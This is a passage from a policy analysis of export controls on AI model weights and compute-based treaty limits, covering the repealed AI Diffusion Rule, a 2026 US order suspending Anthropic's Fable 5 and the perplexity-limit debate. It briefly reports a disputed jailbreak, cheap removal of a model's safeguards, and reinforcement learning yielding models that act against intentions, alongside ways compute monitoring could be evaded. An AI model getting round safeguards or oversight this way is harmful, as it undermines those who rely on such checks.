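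The two versions give the same result only if a model trained with more operations is always more capable. But Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 using about 6×10²⁴ operations, compared with Grok 4's 5×10²⁶. Under the bureau's explanation, any open model slightly better than Kimi K2.5 would have freed Grok 4 from control. Under Note 2, N would still have been far below 10²⁶, so Grok 4 would have stayed controlled. The exemption would therefore have the least effect when open-weight developers were improving their efficiency fastest, which is also when closed models lose their lead soonest.

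The bureau set a timetable for raising the number of exported chips that approved data-centre operators could have in countries that were neither listed allies nor under embargo. Each company's limit per country was the equivalent of about 40,000 H100 chips in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. The bureau chose these limits to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected a developer to need for the most advanced models. It fixed a separate allowance, for exports under ordinary licences, at about 50,000 H100s per country for the whole period from 2025 to 2027, although a government could have it doubled by giving security assurances.

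An operator whose chips are 12 months behind can be less than 12 months behind in capability, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed. The timetable accounted for bigger clusters but not for this reduction. The allowance rose about threefold a year, so an operator 12 months behind would have about a third of the leader's compute. If the operator's compute keeps growing threefold a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls twofold to sixfold a year, the operator can match the leader's current model in about five to seven months.

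### What the rule would cover in December 2026

If the rule were in force in December 2026, the best published model would probably be Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranks above every closed model released before September on Raschka's index. The table shows which models would need an export licence under each version of the exemption, assuming N is still below 10²⁶.

| Model | By the bureau's explanation | By the text of Note 2 |
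|---|---|---|
| Any open-weight model | No | No |
| Closed, fewer than 10²⁶ operations | No | No |
| Closed, at least 10²⁶ operations, weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro (such as Grok 4) | No | Yes |
| Closed, at least 10²⁶ operations, stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes |

If the control worked as the explanation describes, it would have shrunk to the few closed models released since about September and any stronger unreleased ones. Its text, however, would still cover every closed model trained on 10²⁶ operations or more, regardless of age.

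The assumption about N is probably correct, but there is no public figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro's training compute to confirm it. To reach 10²⁶ operations, Moonshot would have needed about 17 times the compute it used for Kimi K2.5, which it released only nine months earlier. N could be higher than Moonshot's own total if the company used efficient methods it has not published. If N were 3×10²⁶, for example, closed models trained with fewer operations would be exempt, but Grok 4 would not.

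Either version could lift controls on a model with one especially dangerous skill. An aggregate of benchmarks would hide a gap like the one between Kimi K3 and the best closed models at exploiting browser flaws. If an open model overtook a closed one on the aggregate, the version in the explanation would lift controls on the closed model even if it were still far better at hacking.

The threshold would also miss models trained more efficiently. By December 2026, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 using about 3×10²⁵ operations if the number required halved each year, or 3×10²⁴ if it fell sixfold each year. A closed model trained with so few operations would need no licence, although officials had expected models of that ability to make serious attacks much easier. The bureau would probably have accepted this, since it expected models behind the frontier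 to become available from foreign sources.

One provision covered models trained on another model's outputs. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer also had to count the operations that produced the data. If the model that produced the data was also closed, the developer had to count its training operations too. A company therefore could not avoid the control by using its largest model to generate most of the training data for a small one.

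The provision would rarely have applied to rivals who distil American models. Even the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have taken from Claude are far less than a tenth of the more than ten trillion tokens used to train many leading models. The main Chinese developers accused of distillation also publish their weights, and published models were exempt.

### Withdrawal and the chip rule of November 2026

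The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, just as companies would have had to start complying with most of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 and notes that it "has never been enforced".

The new rule's own measures all concern chips. The main one covers companies that get access to chips they could not import by renting computing power in another country's data centres. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or an embargoed country such as China. Officials decide each application on its merits. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days to keep serving them.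 The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. US-based companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this second measure. A third measure gives chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to have advanced chips made abroad without a licence.

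The AI Diffusion Rule had a narrower restriction on remote use. Companies in allied countries that received chips without a licence had to certify that they would not rent out enough computing power for customers from other countries to train a model covered by ECCN 4E091. The new rule does not depend on the ECCN 4E091 threshold, so falling training costs will not make it obsolete in the same way. Officials will, however, have to keep deciding what volume is significant.

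The new rule could also make guarded weights useful for longer by cutting the compute that Chinese developers can use. Despite the repeal, the government can still control weights by requiring licences for particular models without a general threshold, as it did in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

### Comparing computers and weights

In both cases officials used an amount of computation to decide what needed a licence, and availability to decide what to release. This avoids burdening exporters with controls that don't keep the technology from anyone. But a machine or model does not become safe because rivals can get one like it. When Clinton raised the computer limit to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of the military applications in the 1998 study fell between the old civilian limit and the new one. The AI Diffusion Rule would likewise have freed a closed model from control regardless of whether defenders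 were ready for what it could do.

Both controls applied to single items, but buyers could combine uncontrolled ones, as they did by linking computers into clusters. In AI, a rival can partly make up for a weaker published model by using more compute on each answer. The remote-access rule partly responds to the same weakness in chip controls, because it covers who uses the computing power as well as where the hardware is.

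A computer's speed has a fairly stable meaning. A machine of 10,000 MTOPS could do at least as much in 2000 as in 1995, so officials only had to decide how far to raise the limit. Whether to raise or lower a threshold on training operations, however, depends on which of two purposes it serves, and no single threshold can serve both for long. A government that wants to control only the newest models has to raise it as developers use more compute, while one that wants to contain a fixed capability has to lower it, because developers need fewer operations each year to reach that capability.

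Training operations also measure a model's ability much less accurately than MTOPS measured a computer's speed. The 1997 review found that MTOPS was off by about a factor of two, whereas Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with 1/86 of the compute. The limit for computers rose by a factor of about 1.7 a year, while the compute needed for a given AI capability probably falls by a factor of 2 to 15 a year. Goodman and colleagues' annual review would be too slow at the upper end of that range.

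Computers are easier to recover than weights, because a government could return a stolen weights file and keep a copy. In the 1990s Russia reportedly evaded US licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory. After two years of negotiations, it agreed to move them to a civilian computing centre. China returned an American computer that had reached a military research institute.

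Fast processors spread in the 1990s because millions of ordinary customers wanted them, and no single company could have stopped this. But the strongest open-weight models come from a handful of developers, who could stop publishing for commercial reasons or because their governments told them to. If they did, the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption would stop expanding, and a licensing rule could deny small buyers a capability for much longer than the six to eight months typical of early 2026.

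The computer limits were in force for years, and Goodman and colleagues judged that the earlier Cold War controls had worked better than anyone could reasonably have expected. The government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule only four months after publishing it, so that decision is not evidence that falling training costs had made its control on weights useless.

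## Which states and firms gain from weight controls

A control on model weights can expire within a year and still have lasting effects on who earns money from AI and who depends on whom. Some critics say these controls mainly redistribute advantage, because the capability spreads anyway and whoever had it first keeps the customers won in the meantime. This claim needs to be split up by who gains, because a control might favour leading firms over followers, closed developers over open ones, the controlling state over its rivals, or that state's allies over everyone else.

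The effects also depend on whether a government restricts weights or access. Under a rule that restricts only weights, the developer keeps its foreign customers and its model is harder to copy, whereas under a ban on foreign use it loses those customers. The US order of June 2026 restricted access, so it is better evidence about access controls than about weight controls.

### The order of June 2026

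On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence for any foreign person's access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only selected customers had it. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide.

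Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and repair its flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

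If Anthropic was right, the order denied foreign hackers almost nothing, because they could still use GPT-5.5. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises the same doubt about restricting any single provider, which may only determine who gets a capability easily and who has to look elsewhere. If Sacks was right, the order removed a dangerous tool for 18 days, but American defenders lost access to it too.

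Late in June the department let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set: Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

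### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

US export rules cover "technology" as well as goods. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control. Model weights fit the rules best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. A model's answers might count if they contained information needed to develop something already controlled, such as software for cyberattacks. It is doubtful that the rules cover merely using the model, because they have not traditionally applied to software that foreigners use over the internet.

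Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the order probably stretched the law. A user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The provision that Commerce cited was also an odd choice, because it concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, while the order applied to foreigners of every nationality.

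The government's best reply would be that selling Fable 5's answers gives away part of the technology if a rival can train its own model on enough of them, a process called distillation. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule does not cover the version of ordinary software that computers run, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This comparison is stronger legally than technically, since distillation may account for half or more of Chinese developers' catch-up. But distillation takes an enormous number of answers, so the government's argument supports limits on bulk use more than a ban on every foreign customer.

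The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many members doubted existing law went that far. A court might have settled the question after Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. Legion said that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*), although the model had been available for only three days. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the department can threaten another company with the same kind of order, and that company will not know whether the order is lawful.

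### Leading firms and their followers

Complying with a control has a fixed cost, which takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentioned the burden on small firms in a 2025 comment. If secure storage, lawyers and record-keeping cost $10 million a year, they would take up a fifth of a start-up's $50 million budget. Anthropic spends about $10 million on compute every two or three hours.

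A compute threshold can exempt small developers from weight controls. The 2025 licensing rule applied only to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which cost roughly $100 million at Grok 4's prices. A developer that could afford such a run could also afford the legal costs of licensing. But a fixed threshold protects fewer small firms as chips get cheaper. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing 49 per cent a year, the same run will cost about $20 million after four years.

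No such threshold protects small firms that are customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the work involved. A company had to find every internal tool that might send requests to either model, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically. It also had to work out which foreign employees and contractors could use those tools, even indirectly. A bank has staff for this, but a ten-person software firm may find it cheaper to avoid the model.

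Leading firms can also gain from exceptions to a control. The companies that got Mythos 5 back first could search their software for flaws while others waited. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. If regulators adopt it, smaller developers will have to meet a standard that larger competitors wrote, perhaps to fit safeguards those competitors already had.

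However, the June order hurt Anthropic, a leading firm. Fable 5 was its most powerful model on general sale, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar export controls on competitors' models. OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, but it could keep selling GPT-5.5 everywhere. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. When officials decide case by case, a firm's relations with the government may matter as much as its size.

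### Closed and open developers

A ban on publishing weights would require no change from closed developers, but open developers would have to give up their product. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) therefore argues that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems in the United States and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

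Under the 2025 licensing rule, a foreign company that trained a large model on American chips needed no licence to send it abroad if it published the weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes this exemption as an escape hatch that would push countries outside the allied circle towards open models. The rule would have protected American closed developers from copying, but it would also have given their foreign competitors a reason to undercut them.

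Companies on both sides of the open-weights debate argue for their own business interests. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, presents open-source software as a shared foundation for generations of American engineers. Microsoft rents out computers on which customers run open models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, says in a statement on open weights that it worries most about authoritarian governments using powerful AI for permanent military superiority or repression. It adds that publishing weights is irrelevant to this danger, because the most dangerous model may be one that China trains secretly for its army. By that reasoning, a ban on publishing American weights would do little about that threat.

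The best argument for banning the publication of model weights is that only open releases are irreversible, so treating open and closed developers the same would ignore a real difference in risk. But a ban works only if it covers the models people would otherwise download, and an American ban would not cover Chinese models.

### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance. They also found that no American open-weight model offers the same combination at a competitive price.

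The investigators collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of these figures.

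Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. When a company replaces a closed American model with a downloaded Chinese one, the American developer loses revenue but the Chinese developer may gain none. Most of the benefit goes to the company and to whoever rents it chips. This could change, since the committees report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

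The chairmen compare the situation with telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment. DoorDash's experience suggests that replacing a model is much easier, because the work is mostly testing and rewriting software. It estimated that replacing one Chinese model, which was embedded in a larger system, would take six months. The committees make a better point about tracing. People can rename a Chinese model and build it into other products, so a company may not know that it depends on one.

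These findings show that Chinese models have spread, but not that American controls caused it. The committees opened their investigation in April, two months before the Anthropic order. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes another customer, the AI assistant company Lindy, which moved from Claude Sonnet to DeepSeek V4 Flash and gave cost as its reason.

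### Whether the order drove customers away

Other developers tried to use the order to promote their own models. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as available without borders. Japan's Sakana promoted Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) called open-weight coding models from Cohere, Moonshot and Z.ai an instant second source for companies.

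Graylin and Rosenwasser treat announcements like these as responses to the order. The timing and advertising may have been responses, but training a frontier model takes a long time, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before the letter arrived. A competitor's advertisement also doesn't show that anyone bought the product.

The rise of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter began in late 2024, long before the order. To isolate the order's effect, researchers would need daily figures for the same customers before and after 12 June. Even those figures might show little, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and few customers could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also remained available throughout, so the easiest replacement for many customers would have been another Anthropic model.

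The order could still have changed plans that take longer to carry out. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Saif Khan, speaking at a conference that month, predicted that much of the world would, at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier ones. This is a reasonable forecast for cautious buyers, who might take a year or two to act on that preference.

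### The controlling state and its rivals

Weight controls are meant to disadvantage a rival state, so they should be judged by how much the rival loses compared with what the controlling state gives up. China loses less than most countries because its developers can train competitive models within months. A country without such developers loses more, but it is also less of a threat.

The controlling state's losses depend on how the control is designed. A rule that covers only weights costs little revenue. The June order put all foreign revenue from two models at risk, and it also affected staff who were not citizens or permanent residents. Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect on staff when they conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most engineers at some leading laboratories. They note that people born abroad make up as much as 70 per cent of the technical staff there,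 but many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. Rozenshtein makes the narrower and stronger objection that the order could have kept out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault that worried the government.

A rival can also copy the policy. In July, FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cited a Reuters report that China was considering export controls on its own models, partly because the models are getting better at hacking. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach in which developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

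By October Beijing had made a formal proposal. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) argues that China does not intend to cut off the supply now but wants to show that it can. If China did stop publishing its best models, the United States would gain because its weight controls would last longer, and China would have a capability that most other countries lacked. Companies and governments with no frontier developer of their own would lose, including American companies that rely on Qwen.

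### Allies and states outside the circle

Under the 2025 rule, companies based in 18 allied countries could have run closed American models on their own servers, while most companies elsewhere would have had to buy access. The government never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how much business would have moved.

The June order did not distinguish allies from other countries, and a British hospital lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. The episode weakened allies' expectation of continued supply, one of the main benefits of an alliance.

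States that want an alternative usually start from open weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national model, the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think and a model published by Rio de Janeiro's city government all build on Qwen. An essay in Lawfare warns that this may replace one dependence with another. It compares free weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to build Ethiopia's telecoms network. Ethiopia later needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. Free weights are likewise of little use without chips, software and engineers, which the same companies would like to sell.

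The comparison understates one advantage of a downloaded model. If a foreign government cuts off a hosted model, the customer loses access that day. If China stopped publishing model weights, a country that had saved Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have it. The model would fall further behind the best closed models every month, but the country would have time to find a new supplier. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, treats the prospect of fewer open releases as a problem of AI sovereignty, meaning a state's control over the AI it relies on. On the evidence so far, copies of open weights offer more sovereignty than a subscription but much less than the ability to train a model.

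### What remains after a control expires

The loss to excluded competitors ends with the control only if customers leave as soon as an equivalent model appears. Suppose a developer has a capability to itself for seven months and wins customers at a steady rate. By the end, the average customer has paid for three and a half months. If a tenth of them then leave each month, the average customer pays for about ten more months, and nearly three-quarters of the revenue from these customers comes after the control no longer denies anyone the capability. If half leave each month, that share falls to a little over a third.

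Falling prices reduce these amounts. If the developer has to match the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a given level of performance after the seven months, the customers who leave at a rate of a tenth a month bring in only about half of the revenue after expiry. The developer gains more from the chance to sell those customers its next model and to spend the money on training it. This gain lasts as long as the developer stays ahead, which depends on its lead in compute as well as on the control.

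Actual customers seem to stay with a model for very different lengths of time. Lindy left Claude to save money. A company that only sends questions to a hosted model can often switch by changing a few lines of code and repeating its tests. A company that has trained a model further on its own records, as Airbnb may have done with its customised versions of Qwen, has to repeat that training when it switches. A government that has certified one model for its hospitals might keep it for years.

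American developers of closed models have a head start in capability, but not a similar lead in how widely others build on their models. Alibaba's Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). Qwen was rarely the most capable model available, but it spread because it was free, good enough and easy to alter. The commission describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open-weight models.

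The claim that weight controls give frontier firms a lasting advantage is therefore weaker than critics suggest, at least while free alternatives keep appearing. If open developers stopped publishing, excluded customers would have nowhere else to go, and the advantage could last much longer. For the controlling state, the most lasting effect may be a loss of foreign trust. Fable 5 was back after 19 days, but a foreign government choosing a supplier in 2028 will still remember that it disappeared overnight.

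### The security case for unequal effects

A government that believes a model can help attackers has to deny somebody access to it, so unequal effects alone are not an argument against a control. The people denied access may also benefit. If a criminal group cannot get a model that writes exploits, hospitals in countries without access to the model are safer too.

The House committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026, using a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Removing the Z.ai model's safeguards would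 cost a few thousand dollars.

Both examples strengthen the case for delaying the publication of dangerous models. They give weaker support to controls on American weights, because the South Korean attacker used a Chinese model and Z.ai had its own. By this measure, a control on Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months, which helped those who had the model and could repair their software in that time.

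When the Commerce Department relaxed the June order, it first restored access for American companies and agencies. That left many defenders without access, including foreign banks and water companies that face the same attackers. Guarding the weights does not require excluding them, because a developer can let a vetted foreign hospital use a model on the developer's own servers and withdraw access if someone abuses it. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, who supports targeted controls on frontier capabilities, warns that overly broad ones push developers towards Chinese models and hardware. A control that excluded likely attackers and admitted foreign defenders would keep most of the security benefit and give other countries less reason to look for another supplier.

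## Treaty obligations designed for falling training costs

States can take years to negotiate a treaty, and they usually want it to last for years more. If it covers only models trained with more than a fixed number of operations, better training methods will soon let developers build equally capable models below the limit. Negotiators can allow for this by lowering the limit on a schedule, tying it to the best models at the time, defining it by what models can do, or letting duties lapse unless the parties renew them. They can limit chips and training as well as weights, so that rivals have less compute to use with better methods.

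### A threshold that falls on a schedule

Suppose a treaty covers every model trained with at least L operations, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year. To keep covering models with that capability, the limit after t years must be L/a^t. If L is 10²⁶ and the compute needed falls threefold a year, the limit must fall to 10²⁶/3⁵, or about 4×10²³, after five years. The table shows the limit for other rates and the number of H100 chips needed to train a model at that limit in three months, at the per-chip speed of xAI's Grok 4 run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 23,000 chips.

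| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Limit after five years | Chips for a three-month run at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3×10²⁴ | About 700 |
| 3-fold | 4×10²³ | About 94 |
| 6-fold | 1.3×10²² | 3 |
| 10-fold | 10²¹ | Less than 1 |

With a schedule, the parties don't have to reopen the treaty each time training methods improve. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used one for gases that damage the ozone layer. It froze consumption of the main ones at 1986 levels, then required cuts of 20 per cent and later 50 per cent. But those cuts fell on a fairly small group of manufacturers, while a falling compute limit affects more people every year.

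A training run at today's limit of 10²⁶ operations costs roughly $100 million. If the limit falls threefold each year and chip performance per dollar keeps growing 49 per cent a year, a run at the limit would cost about $56,000 after five years. Nobody knows how many organisations would train models at that price. If, for illustration, ten developers cross the limit today and the number grows fivefold with each tenfold fall in the price of a run at the limit, the falling limit would cover about 1,900 developers after five years, while a limit fixed at 10²⁶ would cover about 40.

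Most of the newcomers would be universities, hospitals and small firms, many of them training harmless models. A treaty could exempt models for narrow uses, such as reading medical scans, but inspectors would then have to check the purpose of each training run as well as its size.

Inspection also gets harder as the limit falls. Scher and Thiergart consider restricting how much data can enter and leave a group of chips promising. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links inside and an outside connection that can carry a model's answers but is too slow to join a larger training run. With H100 chips, such a group would need about 44 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors could safely ignore what it was computing if that were the limit. If the limit fell threefold each year, it would be about 4×10²³ operations after five years. The group could perform that many in about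 66 days, so the same restriction would no longer stop a violation.

The parties also have to guess in advance how fast training compute requirements will fall. If they schedule a threefold fall each year and the true rate is sixfold, then after five years a developer can reach the capability with a thirty-second of the compute that the treaty allows. If the true rate is twofold, the limit ends up more than seven times too low and unintentionally covers weaker models. Negotiators worried about a catastrophe would accept the second error to avoid the first, but every model covered unnecessarily makes the treaty less popular.

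A limit of 10²⁶ training operations may already be too high. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. That tenfold cut offsets about two years of progress if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, but only one year if it falls tenfold, so regulators would soon have to cut the limit again.

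McCandlish expects the lower limit to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Outsiders cannot check this while its competitors keep their figures secret. backslashN, a user of the forum LessWrong, took the disclosure as really bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more compute. Even a run of 10²⁵ operations takes three months on about 2,300 H100 chips, far too many to hide in an office. The disclosure shows that a fixed limit can miss important models, but monitoring large data centres would still catch them if the limit were lower.

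Parties to a treaty would need to verify such figures without relying on company announcements. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which each data centre declares what its chips have done. Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust, then check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. As the limit falls, inspectors can tolerate fewer unexplained chip-hours.

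### A definition relative to the frontier

A treaty could use a compute threshold that rises with the leading models, rather than one that falls over time. It might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5×10²⁵ operations. The treaty would cover only the handful of developers near the frontier, however cheap training became, and the parties would not have to forecast algorithmic progress.

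The weakness is that a dangerous model leaves the treaty's scope when better ones appear. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, the limit will be about 5×10²⁸ operations after five years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 5×10²⁵ operations today will by then take about 2×10²³. Anyone could then train a model with that capability using about 1/250,000 of the treaty's compute limit. The relative exemption in the 2025 US licensing rule had the same weakness.

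A relative definition also requires the parties to know where the frontier is. Developers use models internally before they release them, so a limit based on public models would be too low and cover more developers than the parties intended. A developer might hide its largest run to avoid scrutiny, or a state might exaggerate one to free its other companies from the treaty.

This design suits duties meant to slow the leaders down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before they use it for AI research. This requirement would not become obsolete, because a new wait would start with each such model. But it would not apply to a follower that only catches up, so followers could narrow the gap during each wait. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late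 November Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by six weeks, citing the danger of AI systems improving themselves.

### A definition by tested capability

A government worried about models that can help a novice make a pathogen could have the treaty define the models it covers by that ability. The definition would not need to change as developers needed less compute. It is difficult, however, to find a way of measuring the ability that rival developers will accept and cannot easily manipulate. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about one such measurement in November and December 2026.

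The measurement was perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely pieces. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a measure that different developers could share. He published OpenAI's own measurements to start the process.

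Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in predicting text, and he expects more of them when log-perplexity on OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross the first until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar case for agreed limits at the end of the month, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

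A limit based on perplexity is less easily undercut by efficient training than one based on compute. If a new method produces the same model with a tenth of the operations, the model could fall below a compute limit, but its perplexity is unchanged. A staff member of the evaluation group METR made this point in a personal comment, noting that much of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute. During pre-training, developers can also track the loss, which determines perplexity, so they could stop at the limit, before a dangerous model exists.

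On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but doubts that a limit can be based on it, and he gives three objections. The main one is that loss measures only pre-training, so it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The table uses OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, as Faisal reports them.

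| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differ in capability, scoring 130, 133 and 140, despite having nearly the same loss. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. A treaty could therefore use a low loss as a reason to inspect a model, but should not treat a high loss as proof that a model is harmless.

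Kaplan also thinks developers could manipulate the loss by adjusting how they train, making it worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. If a treaty limited only pre-training, he expects developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. As evidence, he says that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and that faulty ones seem to have contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

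Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Davidmanheim points out that this makes each token easier to predict, so a simple comparison of loss per token would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to oppose that version of the rule, although Kaplan's strongest evidence compares OpenAI's models with one another. Measuring loss per letter on a shared text would remove the effect of tokens, but the text would have to stay secret because a developer that trained on it could predict it almost perfectly.

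In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) observes that OpenAI's curve shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more useful. Regulators relying on this measure alone would have thought that progress had nearly stopped. OpenAI acknowledges that the test text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement itself partly explains the shape of the curve.

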